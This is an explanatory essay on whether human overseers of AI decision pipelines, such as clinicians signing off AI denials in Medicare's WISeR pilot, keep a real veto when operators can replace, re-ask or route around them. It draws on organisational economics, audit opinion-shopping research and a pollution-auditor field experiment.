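# Replaceable Human Overseers and the Loss of Veto Power in AI Pipelines

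## What is a human overseer, and what makes a veto real?

Hospitals, lenders, employers and welfare agencies use some version of human oversight of artificial intelligence, and several laws require it for decisions that can seriously hurt people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. The overseer is the person with that task. The operator is the organisation or manager that runs the system and chooses the overseer. The operator usually pays the overseer and usually wants the output to go through. Can an overseer stop anything the operator wants if the operator can replace them?

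### One pipeline

Since January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states. Patients need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private technology companies handle the requests. A company's AI system reads each request and issues an initial decision. If that decision is a denial, a licensed clinician must sign off before it becomes formal, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has the same requirement in its payment rules. A Medicare claims contractor then generally pays claims that passed the review and denies those that did not, and denials can go to the existing appeals process, according to the copy of the Congressional Record on congress.wiki (2026).

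The AI system proposes a denial, a clinician approves or refuses it, and the company acts. A clinician who vetoes a denial helps the patient and costs the company money. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* cites a government audit office's finding that CMS calculates the companies' pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim." But a company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal, and CMS can withhold money from a company, or drop the company, for inaccurate decisions. All of these incentives fall on the company, which decides what to reward in its clinicians.

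### Where the people sit

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a human "in the loop" when the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution. The clinician in WISeR has this role. A human "on the loop" can prevent or change decisions that the system otherwise produces by default. If WISeR's clinicians were on the loop, each denial would go out after, say, an hour unless a clinician objected.

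People can also set the limits in advance, as CMS does when it picks the procedures that need approval. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines had already listed three approaches, called human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. People can also review the results afterwards, as CMS did when it wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned.

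The overseer's position determines what happens when they do nothing. A denial goes out only if the clinician at a gate signs it, whereas at a switch it goes out unless the clinician stops it. An operator can therefore get past a switch when the supervisor is distracted or absent, but needs somebody's signature to get past a gate.

Baum and Laux's definition applies to a particular human. If a second clinician can sign the same denial, no individual clinician meets the definition, because the denial can be issued without her. The denial still needs a signature from someone in that post, but the person who holds the post may not be able to block it.

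### Formal and real authority

A veto is the ability to stop an output or action so that it stays stopped unless the overseer agrees to release it or a separate, independent body reverses her. If a clinician blocks a denial and the company gets a colleague to sign it, she had no veto because she only delayed the denial. Her veto is still real if a review body that does not answer to the company overturns her.

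Formal authority is the right to decide, as set out in a rule, a contract or a job description. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes override authority as "the formal right to refuse, modify, or replace an output." Real authority is effective control over what happens. The WISeR clinician has formal authority because CMS put it in writing. Whether she has real authority depends on what the company does after she refuses.

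The doctor's veto power is distinct from her skill. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), a study in which the reviewers are language models, treats a reviewer's quality (how well it judges) and its power (which of its judgments the institution makes binding) as separate design variables. The same distinction applies to people, since an excellent clinician's refusals may be ignored while a careless colleague's are enforced.

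### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer reduces risk if and only if she meets four conditions, each of which comes in degrees.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. In WISeR, withholding her signature must stop the denial from going out. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the workplace ignores by default. They still count unattractive options as real, such as pressing a stop button for fun and halting an entire production line.

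The clinician needs epistemic access, which is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision she faces. She must have the patient's records, know the coverage rule and understand roughly what the AI system can get wrong.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the courses open to her and follow through. Exhaustion can take that away, and so can a job too dull for anyone to stay alert. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A clinician with a long queue of denials would feel a similar frustration. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adds that a threat from another person can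 undermine self-control, because that person is then directing the overseer's decisions.

Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A clinician who mostly wants to please the company doesn't meet this requirement, nor does one who dislikes the AI system and blocks everything it proposes. Sterz and colleagues note that even requiring overseers to explain themselves can backfire. If every override means filing a report, an overseer who doubts she can justify her decision in writing may let the output stand.

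An easily replaceable overseer faces two problems, a threat before she decides and a bypass afterwards. Suppose the company lets it be known that clinicians who block many denials do not get their contracts renewed. Blocking is now unattractive but still a real option, so the clinician keeps her causal power, while the fear of losing her job acts on her self-control and, over time, on her intentions. Now suppose the company says nothing and quietly passes the files she blocks to a colleague. Her refusal is then a pseudo-option, because it will not matter however brave she is.

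### Three failures with the same paper trail

When oversight fails, the file usually shows that the system proposed something wrong and a human approved it. At least three different failures could produce that same record.

The reviewer may not have noticed the error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when evidence against it is available. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Fatigue and skills faded from lack of use have the same effect. Reliable systems make the problem worse, because it is sensible for reviewers to attend to something else when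 the machine is nearly always right.

A reviewer may also notice a problem but have no right to stop it. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

In other cases, reviewers had the right to veto but were under pressure not to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against welfare records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible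 for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume.

Replaceable overseers belong under this last failure, but the two cases are imperfect examples of it. The Polish advisers also had too much work and too little training, so some of them probably never saw the errors. Where a manager banned overrides, the adviser had in effect lost the right to override. In both countries, the pressure that EDPS describes came from managers and targets, and neither account includes a reviewer who lost their job for refusing.

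When a reviewer approves a wrong output, two questions help to explain why. The first is whether she would have called it wrong if asked in private with nothing at stake. If not, she missed the error. The second is whether the rules would have counted her refusal if she had made it on the record. If they would not, she lacked the right to veto. If both answers are yes, the next question is what she stood to lose by refusing.

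Sorting these failures matters because training and better screens help a reviewer who misses errors, but not one who sees the error and signs anyway. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether an overseer intervenes at all depends partly on their willingness and on the economic and reputational downsides of stepping in. *LAAF* lists "institutional willingness to bear the cost of an override" among the things that oversight mechanisms cannot guarantee.

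These failures can turn into one another. A reviewer who learns that her objections change nothing has little reason to keep looking for errors, and after a year she may no longer see them. An investigator who arrived then would diagnose automation bias. Reviewers may also approve decisions that suit the operator out of loyalty, so such approvals do not prove that anyone was afraid. EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow an AI system built to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out.

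### Three ways to replace an overseer

Imagine a WISeR company with a stubborn clinician.

- **Another person:** the company hands the denial she blocked to a second clinician, who signs it.
- **An automated check:** the company has a second AI model confirm denials, and no clinician reads them.
- **A different route:** the company sends the request back as incomplete, so that there is never a denial for her to refuse.

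The replacement cost is what the operator loses, in money, delay, legal risk and reputation, by doing any of these. It can differ greatly among the three. CMS requires a clinician's review, so using the automated check would plainly break the rules. But a requirement that a clinician sign does not by itself stop the company from asking a second clinician, and a rule about denials does not apply to a request that is never denied.

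Overseers are often replaced for innocent reasons. Clinicians go on leave, some are bad at the job, and a second opinion can be a good idea. But it should raise suspicion when the operator picks a second reviewer only after the first says no.

### Why a low refusal rate proves little

A reviewer's refusal rate alone doesn't show whether her veto is real. Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 proposed denials and refuses 10, or 1%. If the AI system got exactly those 10 wrong, she made no mistakes, but if it got 200 wrong, she let at least 190 bad denials through. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes the same point about outputs that reviewers approve unchanged, which may mean that the model is strong or that the review is a formality.

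A working veto can also reduce how often the overseer needs to use it. If the company knows that the clinician will block flimsy denials, and that the block will hold, it has a reason to fix the system or stop sending her such denials. Baum and Laux allow for something close to this. A watchful person who does not intervene does not change that particular output, but would have refused a defective one, and they count this as much of what makes oversight effective.

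The override rate also depends on how inclined the reviewer is to intervene. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, two language models could take essentially the same actions, including leaving the proposal alone. Qwen left most proposals alone, including many that broke the rules and needed repair, while Mistral replaced proposals even when they were already correct. Their override rates therefore reflected these habits rather than how much authority each model had.

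It is better to compare the refusal rate with the system's measured error rate, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends for reviewing software that AI models write and test. The paper also suggests planting known faults to see how many the reviewer catches. This is a good test of whether she notices faults, but a weaker test of whether she can safely refuse, since rejecting a planted fault does the operator no harm and rejecting a real output might.

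A high refusal rate doesn't prove that an overseer has a veto. A company could let its clinician block a fifth of all denials, then send every blocked denial to a colleague for approval by the afternoon. To find out whether she has a veto, one would have to track the denials she blocked, count how many stayed blocked, and identify who released the rest.

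## Why would being replaceable weaken a veto?

Sociologists and economists studied who really decides inside an organisation long before clinicians began signing off an AI system's denials. Their theories disagree about where power comes from, and only some treat replaceability as a major factor.

### Being hard to substitute

In many organisations, one department gets its way more often than another of the same rank. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) attributes this to how well a department copes with uncertainty, how central it is to everyone else's work, and how hard it is to replace. Suppose only one crew in a brewery can repair the bottling line. Breakdowns are unpredictable, everything downstream waits for the line, and nobody else can fix it, so managers listen to the crew. In the theory's terms, the crew controls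 a "strategic contingency", something the other departments depend on.

Under this theory, the reviewers in Medicare's WISeR pilot would be fairly powerful as a department. No denial becomes formal without them, they help the company judge which denials would survive an appeal, and the payment rules require a clinician. But any one of them is easy to replace. The theory is about departments, so it allows for individual reviewers to have little power even when their department has a lot.

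Strategic contingencies theory did well in its first test, but later results were more mixed. The first study compared departments in small breweries and packaging factories, and Hickson, looking back in 1989 in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, reported that "It worked." Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. *Intraorganizational power in high technology organizations* found that people in high-tech firms saw research and development as the most powerful department, whereas a 1970 study had found that sales was the most powerful in traditional industries. That fits the theory, but it also fits a rival theory, resource dependency. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that a department's power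 came from its place in the whole flow of work rather than from which of two departments needed the other more.

The general idea held up reasonably well, though centrality accounted for part of the results. They don't show how much substitutability matters by itself, and they don't concern individual people.

### Knowing more than the boss

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects that look alike. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because picking blindly could be worse.

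The subordinate decides when he has mastered a file and the boss has not. The probability of this is (1 − E) × e, where E is the chance that the boss has mastered the file and e is the chance that the subordinate has. If the boss masters one file in ten and the subordinate nine in ten, the subordinate decides 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the cases, despite having no formal authority.

If Aghion and Tirole are right, an overseer whom the operator could dismiss tomorrow might still run the process today because she is the one who has read the files. That is a serious challenge to the idea that replaceability decides everything, but it only holds when the boss and the subordinate want roughly similar things. The boss then defers because even the subordinate's favourite project usually does the boss some good. An operator that earns money on every approval knows which answer it wants without reading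 the file. The WISeR clinician's knowledge protects her where the company needs it, such as for spotting denials that will lose on appeal, but gives her little protection elsewhere.

The model also applies to the overseer and the AI system. A clinician who approves an AI system's proposals is the boss with formal authority, but if she has only a minute per file, she is badly informed. She will approve most of what the system proposes, for the reason Aghion and Tirole give. An overseer can thus lose real authority both to a system she can't check and to an operator that can replace her. Making her harder to replace would protect her authority only from the operator.

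An operator that wants its reviewers to read closely also has a reason to let the reviewers' refusals stand. In the model, the subordinate's payoff from studying a case is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the chance that the boss decides the case herself. If the boss goes from never stepping in to deciding half the cases, that payoff falls by half.

### Authority on loan

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) asserts that no contract inside a firm can guarantee that a subordinate's decision will stand. The boss can always overturn it, so only those at the top have formal authority. A subordinate can at most have informal authority through a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because each would lose more later by breaking it than it would gain now.

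Suppose a careful reviewer's willing cooperation is worth $50,000 to a company over the coming years, and she will stop trying once it overrules her. The company then has reason to let her block an item worth $40,000 but not one worth $200,000, so her veto is least reliable on the biggest decisions. Being replaceable weakens it further. If the company can bring in a new reviewer who never heard that it broke its promise to respect vetoes, overruling the first one costs it only the hiring and training of her replacement. It then has reason to respect her veto only on items worth less than that.

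A rule from outside the firm, such as a requirement for a clinician's signature, can protect a veto in a way that an internal promise can't. That requirement keeps the clinician's post in place, but the firm can still replace the person who holds it.

### Guessing the boss's answer

A reviewer can drift towards her manager's view even without being threatened. Managers often can't measure the quality of a judgment, so they rate people by their own impression of the work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that such ratings give workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. If a clinician suspects that her manager would have signed a denial, signing it makes her look competent. This can happen even if the manager sincerely wants accurate reviews, because the firm needs to reward effort that it can only judge subjectively. Prendergast concluded that firms may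 sometimes do better to drop incentive pay and keep their workers honest.

Ewerhart and Schmitz disagreed, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000) that a well-designed "integrity contract" can get both effort and truthful reports from the same worker. So yes-saying results from how firms pay people, and a firm could fix it. But an operator that profits from approvals has little reason to pay for a contract that produces honest refusals.

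### The threat of dismissal

Now take a clinician who has read the file, thinks the denial is wrong, and knows that her refusal would count. Let V be the value she puts on stopping it, in money for convenience, q the chance that refusing costs her the job, and D what losing the job would cost her. She refuses only if

V > q × D.

The operator has its own sum to do. If G is what it would gain from a more compliant reviewer and R is the replacement cost, it replaces her only if

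G > R.

The operator's sum feeds into hers, because q depends on whether she thinks replacing her would pay.

Suppose she costs the company $20,000 over her contract by refusing denials that a colleague would sign. Finding and training another clinician, and answering awkward questions about the change, would cost $50,000, so the company keeps her. She knows this, so q is close to zero and she refuses whenever she thinks a denial is wrong.

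Suppose a vendor then offers an automated check that would do her job for $5,000, and the rules allow it. Replacing her would now save $15,000. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 20% and the cost to her at $30,000, she will refuse only when stopping the denial is worth more than $6,000 to her. She will probably still block a denial that she thinks could kill someone, but she will let less serious mistakes through. Knowing that the company could replace her is enough to change her decisions, even though it has not dismissed anyone or bought the automated check.

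On these assumptions, R limits her power, because the operator gains from replacing her only if she costs it more than R. G can also shrink, since the more often bad approvals hurt the operator later, the less it gains from a reviewer who approves them. For example, a wrong denial that a patient overturns on appeal earns the company nothing. Some operators do replace their overseers. The brokerage MF Global replaced a chief risk officer who had questioned its bet on European government debt, months before the firm collapsed in 2011.

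Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006), in *Disobedience and Authority*, worked out a fuller version of this logic for ordinary workers. A boss gives an order, and a worker who dislikes it can disobey. The boss can't do the job herself and can only dismiss the worker and hire another. Dismissal is a credible threat only if

s < β × H,

where s is the boss's cost of replacing the worker, H is what the boss gains when the work goes her way, and β is the chance that the newcomer shares her preferences.

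β matters a great deal for automated checks. Say H is $100,000. A new clinician who is as likely as not to be equally stubborn gives β = 0.5, so the boss would pay up to $50,000 to make the switch. An operator can test an automated check on old files before buying it, and adjust it until it approves what the operator wants. That might put β at 0.95 and raise the acceptable price to $95,000. Automation would then make replacement cheaper and also worth more. If it thins out the jobs that a dismissed reviewer could go to next, it raises D as well.

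In the model, the more weight a worker gives to the future, the lower the cost of dismissal needed to make her obey. If she disobeys, she gets her way now but loses her job, whereas obeying now lets her keep the job and get her way in the next and last period. She obeys if her cost of dismissal exceeds b × (1 − δ)/δ, where b is what getting her way is worth to her and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the future. With δ at 0.5, the cost of dismissal must exceed b. With δ at 0.9, it only has to exceed a ninth of b.

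Applied to an overseer, this model describes a familiar excuse for approving something she would rather refuse, which is that she needs to keep her job so she can refuse when it matters more. The more she cares about her future refusals, the easier she is to pressure today. In the model, her patience works because no one can punish her in the last period. A real overseer would keep facing the same choice month after month.

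Marino and colleagues tested their theory on corporations with at least 20 employees, using national surveys of US employers from 1996–97 and 2002. Managers and personnel officers rated how much choice workers had in how they did their jobs, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Workers whom the firm found hard to replace had more choice in both surveys, and in 2002 this held after controlling for pay and firm size. Workers also had more choice where the firm had given them general training, which other employers value. This suggests that good outside options help workers get more choice in how they do their jobs.

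This is the most direct evidence here about individual workers, but it is correlational, it comes from managers, and it concerns choosing how to do a task, which is different from refusing to let the task go ahead. The model also fits oversight imperfectly. In the model, the boss's preferred action is the right one and disagreement is disobedience, whereas part of an overseer's job is to disagree. The boss in the model also always needs a worker, but an operator can sometimes act without the overseer, so real overseers may be weaker than the model implies.

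### Who stays

A group of reviewers can become more lenient without any of them feeling afraid or changing their minds. Suppose half of a group of 100 reviewers refuse 8% of items and the other half refuse 2%, for an average of 5%. Each round, the ten strictest leave, and five strict and five lenient reviewers replace them.

| Round | Strict reviewers | Lenient reviewers | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
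| Start | 50 | 50 | 5.0% |
| After 4 | 30 | 70 | 3.8% |
| After 8 | 10 | 90 | 2.6% |
| After 9 | 5 | 95 | 2.3% |

The average then stays at 2.3%, because each round the five remaining strict reviewers leave and five new ones arrive. If the ten who leave were chosen at random, the average would stay at about 5% throughout. Hiring is fair in this example, so the change comes entirely from who leaves.

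Replaceability can weaken a veto without anyone at the top intending it. Suppose that signing a denial takes one click and refusing to sign takes a written explanation. Strict reviewers get through fewer files, rank lowest for speed, and don't get their contracts renewed. Some will quit because they are tired of arguing. The remaining staff could truthfully tell an investigator that nobody had ever pressured them. She would learn more by comparing the past refusal rates of those who left with those of the reviewers who stayed.

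The fall could also be an improvement if most of the strict group's extra refusals were mistakes. The arithmetic shows only how far turnover can shift a group's standard.

Protecting reviewers from dismissal would slow this down, but it could also shift the selection to hiring. Marino and colleagues find that when a firm has to leave decisions to whoever holds a job, it puts more weight on hiring people who share its values. An operator that can't dismiss a reviewer likewise has strong reason to be selective about whom it appoints.

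### Asking until someone says yes

Opinion shopping leaves every reviewer in her job and makes her refusal count for less. If each reviewer passes a particular bad item with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n reviewers passes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reviewer has a 20% chance of passing the item (p = 0.2), the chance that at least one passes it rises from 20% with one reviewer to 49% with three, 67% with five, and 89% with ten.

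An operator willing to ask again will keep doing so as long as p, the chance that a review ends in approval, times its gain from approval exceeds the price of another review. If approval is worth $1,000 and p is 0.2, it will pay up to $200 for each further review. A specialist's second opinion may cost more than that, but rerunning an automated check costs almost nothing.

The formula assumes that reviewers judge independently, but they usually don't, because they went to the same schools, follow the same guidelines and find the same things obvious. Suppose half of all bad items are so blatant that no reviewer would pass them, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of passing any item in the other half. Each reviewer still passes 20% of bad items on average. But the chance that at least one of three reviewers passes a bad item is 39% instead of 49%, and with five reviewers it is 46% instead of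 67%. It can't exceed 50%, however many reviewers the operator asks. If all reviewers always agreed, it would stay at 20%.

When reviewers judge alike, an operator is therefore less likely to get around a veto by asking another reviewer. But the usual reason for adding a second reviewer is to catch what the first missed, and she is less useful for that if they share blind spots. The same goes for automated checks. Running one model twice on the same input mostly repeats its first answer, so an operator that wants a different answer would do better to try other models or reword the request.

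The operator can also choose a lenient reviewer instead of relying on chance. Suppose five reviewers pass bad items at rates of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, which again averages 20%. An operator that knows these rates can send a bad item to the last reviewer first, with a 60% chance that it is approved without any refusal on record.

Seeking a second opinion can be a legitimate way to correct mistaken refusals. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of good items, asking another independent reviewer after each refusal cuts that to 1%, but it also raises the share of bad items that get through from 20% to 36%. The harm comes from stopping at the first yes. If three independent reviewers all voted and the majority decided, only about 10% of bad items would pass, compared with 49% when one yes out of three is enough. These figures don't show how often organisations shop for opinions, which researchers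 have studied most closely among companies that switch auditors.

### An empty queue

An operator can also send the overseer fewer decisions while keeping her in place and respecting her every refusal. If a share s of the bad items reaches her and she stops a share r of those, she stops s × r of all bad items.

Suppose a pipeline produces 100 bad items a month and a reviewer catches 80% of the bad items she sees. If she reviews everything, she stops 80. If the company sends her a random 40% of its output, she stops about 32. If it learns what she tends to refuse and routes those items elsewhere, so that only 10 bad ones reach her, she stops 8. Her catch rate is 80% in all three cases, so any test of her skill would give the same good result. A check on whether the company honours her refusals would also give the same good result each time.

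A company can bypass an overseer in ways that look like routine administration. It might exempt items below a certain value, then split large items into small ones. It might also classify a new decision as an update to one she has already approved. Some of these rules are sensible, since no one can read everything and a reviewer's time should go to the cases that need it. An outsider should worry if the company decides which items she sees based on what she has refused before rather than on how risky the items are.

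Bypassing a reviewer can also attract less attention than dismissing them. A dismissed reviewer may talk to a regulator, and someone may ask about the vacancy. If the operator instead stops sending the reviewer work, the reviewer still appears on the organisation chart.

### When the argument fails

The threat weakens when replacement is slow, public or unlawful, since each raises R. Slow replacement can be enough to protect her veto over a single decision. If hiring another clinician takes three months and the denial must go out by Friday, she can't be replaced in time. Aghion and Tirole note that intervention from above becomes harder when several superiors have to agree to it, so requiring two separate bodies to consent to an overseer's removal should help her too. Marino and colleagues expect bosses to have most control in private firms, less in government, where civil service laws protect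 staff, and least in universities, where professors have tenure.

Making a reviewer hard to dismiss doesn't by itself protect her veto. Unless the rules also prevent it, an operator can still ask a second reviewer or send items elsewhere, just as a dean can leave a tenured professor with no say by sending her nothing to decide. The operator can also pay for agreement. In Marino and colleagues' model, a boss who finds a stubborn worker too expensive to replace may keep her and pay her to comply. A target that rewards reviewers for agreeing with the algorithm could work in much the same way.

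Replaceability also matters less when every candidate shares the same professional standard. If every competent clinician would refuse to approve a given denial, then β is zero and the operator gains nothing by swapping one for another, however easy that is. Turnover can't make the group more lenient, and shopping for a lenient clinician fails because they all give the same answer. But shopping fails reliably only when agreement is nearly unanimous. If 95% of clinicians would refuse and the operator can try 20 picked at random, it has a 64% chance of finding one who won't. A shared standard also protects a clinician's veto only against replacements who hold it, not against an automated check that the operator has tuned to its own preferences.

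Some overseers refuse orders because they don't fear dismissal. They have savings, other offers or a year left until retirement, or they care about the patient more than the job. In the model, the boss may still find it worth giving such a worker the order, because the refusal identifies whom to replace. An overseer who doesn't fear dismissal can therefore veto today's denial and be replaced before the next one, which is how the strict half of the 100 reviewers dwindled.

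A clinician who refuses is safer when others refuse with her. Marino and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that a firm whose workers disobey together "simply cannot afford to fire them all." If an operator can afford to replace five clinicians and twenty refuse, each has a one-in-four chance of dismissal. If dismissal would cost a clinician $30,000, her expected cost of refusing falls to $7,500. This protection depends on each replacement costing at least as much as the one before. But an automated check that can do one clinician's job can probably do all twenty for little more than the cost of replacing the first.

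## Do reviewers judge differently when their job depends on the verdict?

If depending on the operator weakens an overseer's veto, changing who hires and pays her should change her verdicts. Economists tested a very similar change on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment involved no AI, but it is the strongest causal evidence on the question because they randomly assigned factories to the new rules.

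### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires a yearly environmental audit of factories with a high potential to pollute. A private auditor measures what comes out of the chimneys and waste pipes and reports the results to the state regulator. Under the old system, the factory chose the auditor, paid the fee, and could hire someone else the following year. The auditor couldn't shut the factory down, but a reading above the legal limit could lead the regulator to do so.

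*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that left about half of 473 factories under the old system and made four changes for the rest.

- **Assignment:** each factory got an auditor at random, so it could neither pick a lenient one nor drop a strict one.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the factory.
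- **Re-checks:** technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Audit reports under the old system were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but according to independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up passing numbers.

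Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about a fifth of the typical gap between a factory and the average. The worst polluters made the biggest cuts. Changing the auditors' incentives apparently changed the factories' behavior too, because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

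Some auditors worked for factories in both groups during the same period, and the same auditor reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones. The experiment is therefore unlikely to have worked simply by bringing in more honest or more skilled people. The auditors evidently knew how to take a correct reading, and whether they reported it depended on the terms of the job.

The experiment compared the whole package of new terms with the old system, so it can't separate the effect of taking away the factory's choice of auditor from that of the re-checks. A sceptic could say that the re-checks alone would have made auditors honest, even if factories had gone on hiring them. The fixed fee was also higher than what most factories had been paying, which was often too little to cover proper measurements. Some of the false reports may have come from auditors who never did the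 tests, rather than from those who hid the results.

Random assignment and central payment made it safer for an auditor to report a bad reading, since the factory could no longer punish her for it. With re-checks and accuracy pay, a false pass could also lose her money. Both pairs of changes encourage honesty, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. An organisation that copied only random assignment and central payment might get a much smaller effect, or nearly the same one.

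Re-checking a verdict also requires a standard to compare it with. A second team can measure the same chimney and get a number, but two good doctors can disagree about whether a patient is ready to leave a nursing home.

### Companies that change auditors

Financial audits have a similar problem on a much larger scale. A listed company hires an accounting firm to give an opinion on its accounts. A bad report, such as a warning that the company may not survive the year, can frighten lenders and investors. The company can change auditors, so researchers have long suspected companies of opinion shopping, which means looking for an auditor who will give a more favorable opinion.

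The obvious test is whether companies that leave a critical auditor get a better report from the next one. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that US companies were more likely to change auditors after a bad report, but switching didn't make a clean report more likely the next year. This suggests that companies tried to shop for better opinions but mostly failed to get them.

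Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that the report a company receives should instead be compared with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. Suppose 100 struggling companies change auditors. Their old auditors would have criticised 80 of them, and their new auditors criticise 60. Switching spared 20 companies a bad report, but anyone who looked only at the new reports would see that most were bad and conclude that switching was pointless.

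Nobody can observe the report a company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing its auditor, so Lennox estimated it. Using data on UK companies, he modelled how a company's finances, its previous report and a change of auditor together affected its chance of a bad report. He then calculated two probabilities for every company, one for keeping its auditor and one for changing. For example, a company might have a 60% chance of a bad report from its current auditor and a 45% chance from a new one. He found that companies tended to choose the option with the lower chance, and that they would have received bad reports more often if they had made the opposite choice.

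This method also detects companies that shop for a favorable opinion by keeping an unusually lenient auditor. A study of only the companies that switched auditors would miss them. A company normally gets one audit opinion a year, so it can't keep asking auditors until one approves its accounts. It has to predict which auditor will be lenient, and Lennox's results suggest that companies predict this fairly well.

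The method's main weakness is that it relies on a model to estimate the missing report. A company may have information that isn't in the model, such as that a new loan is about to come through. If companies in that position are also more likely to change auditors, a clean report that resulted from the loan will look like a result of the change. Lennox couldn't rule this out because the companies weren't randomly assigned to change auditors. The method also can't detect auditors softening a report to keep a client if all auditors would soften it equally.

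Later studies using the same approach have also found opinion shopping. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) studied China, where audit reports name the individual partners who sign them, and found that companies shopped among partners as well as among firms. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) examined opinions on companies' internal financial controls in the United States and found successful shopping, particularly where more audit firms competed for clients. This fits the theory, since competition makes an auditor easier to replace.

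By contrast, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors of financially distressed US companies were no less likely to warn that a client might fail when they earned more from it. They argued that auditors stood to lose more from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from losing one client. This counts against the simple view that whoever pays for an opinion gets the one they want. It doesn't directly contradict Lennox, because they measured how much money an auditor had at stake, while he measured whether companies picked the right auditor.

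It also matters who decides whether to fire the reviewer. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) found that companies were less likely to dismiss an auditor after a going-concern warning when the board members overseeing the audit were more independent of management. The auditors were formally just as replaceable, but the managers embarrassed by the warning had less say in replacing them.

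### A 1% target

The best-documented case of a company measuring its reviewers against an algorithm comes from US health insurance. Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage, a set of plans that private insurers run with public money. In 2020, UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth, which manages the care patients receive after leaving hospital, including how long their plan pays for a nursing home.

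naviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described how it works. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The algorithm finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates how long this one will need to stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted 17 days.

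The care coordinator follows the patient's progress and gathers the medical records, so she is best placed to notice that the algorithm's date is wrong. She can support a longer stay or send the case to a medical director, a physician who decides whether to deny further coverage.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, care coordinators in 2022 were supposed to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had projected. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. naviHealth calculated it across all of a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

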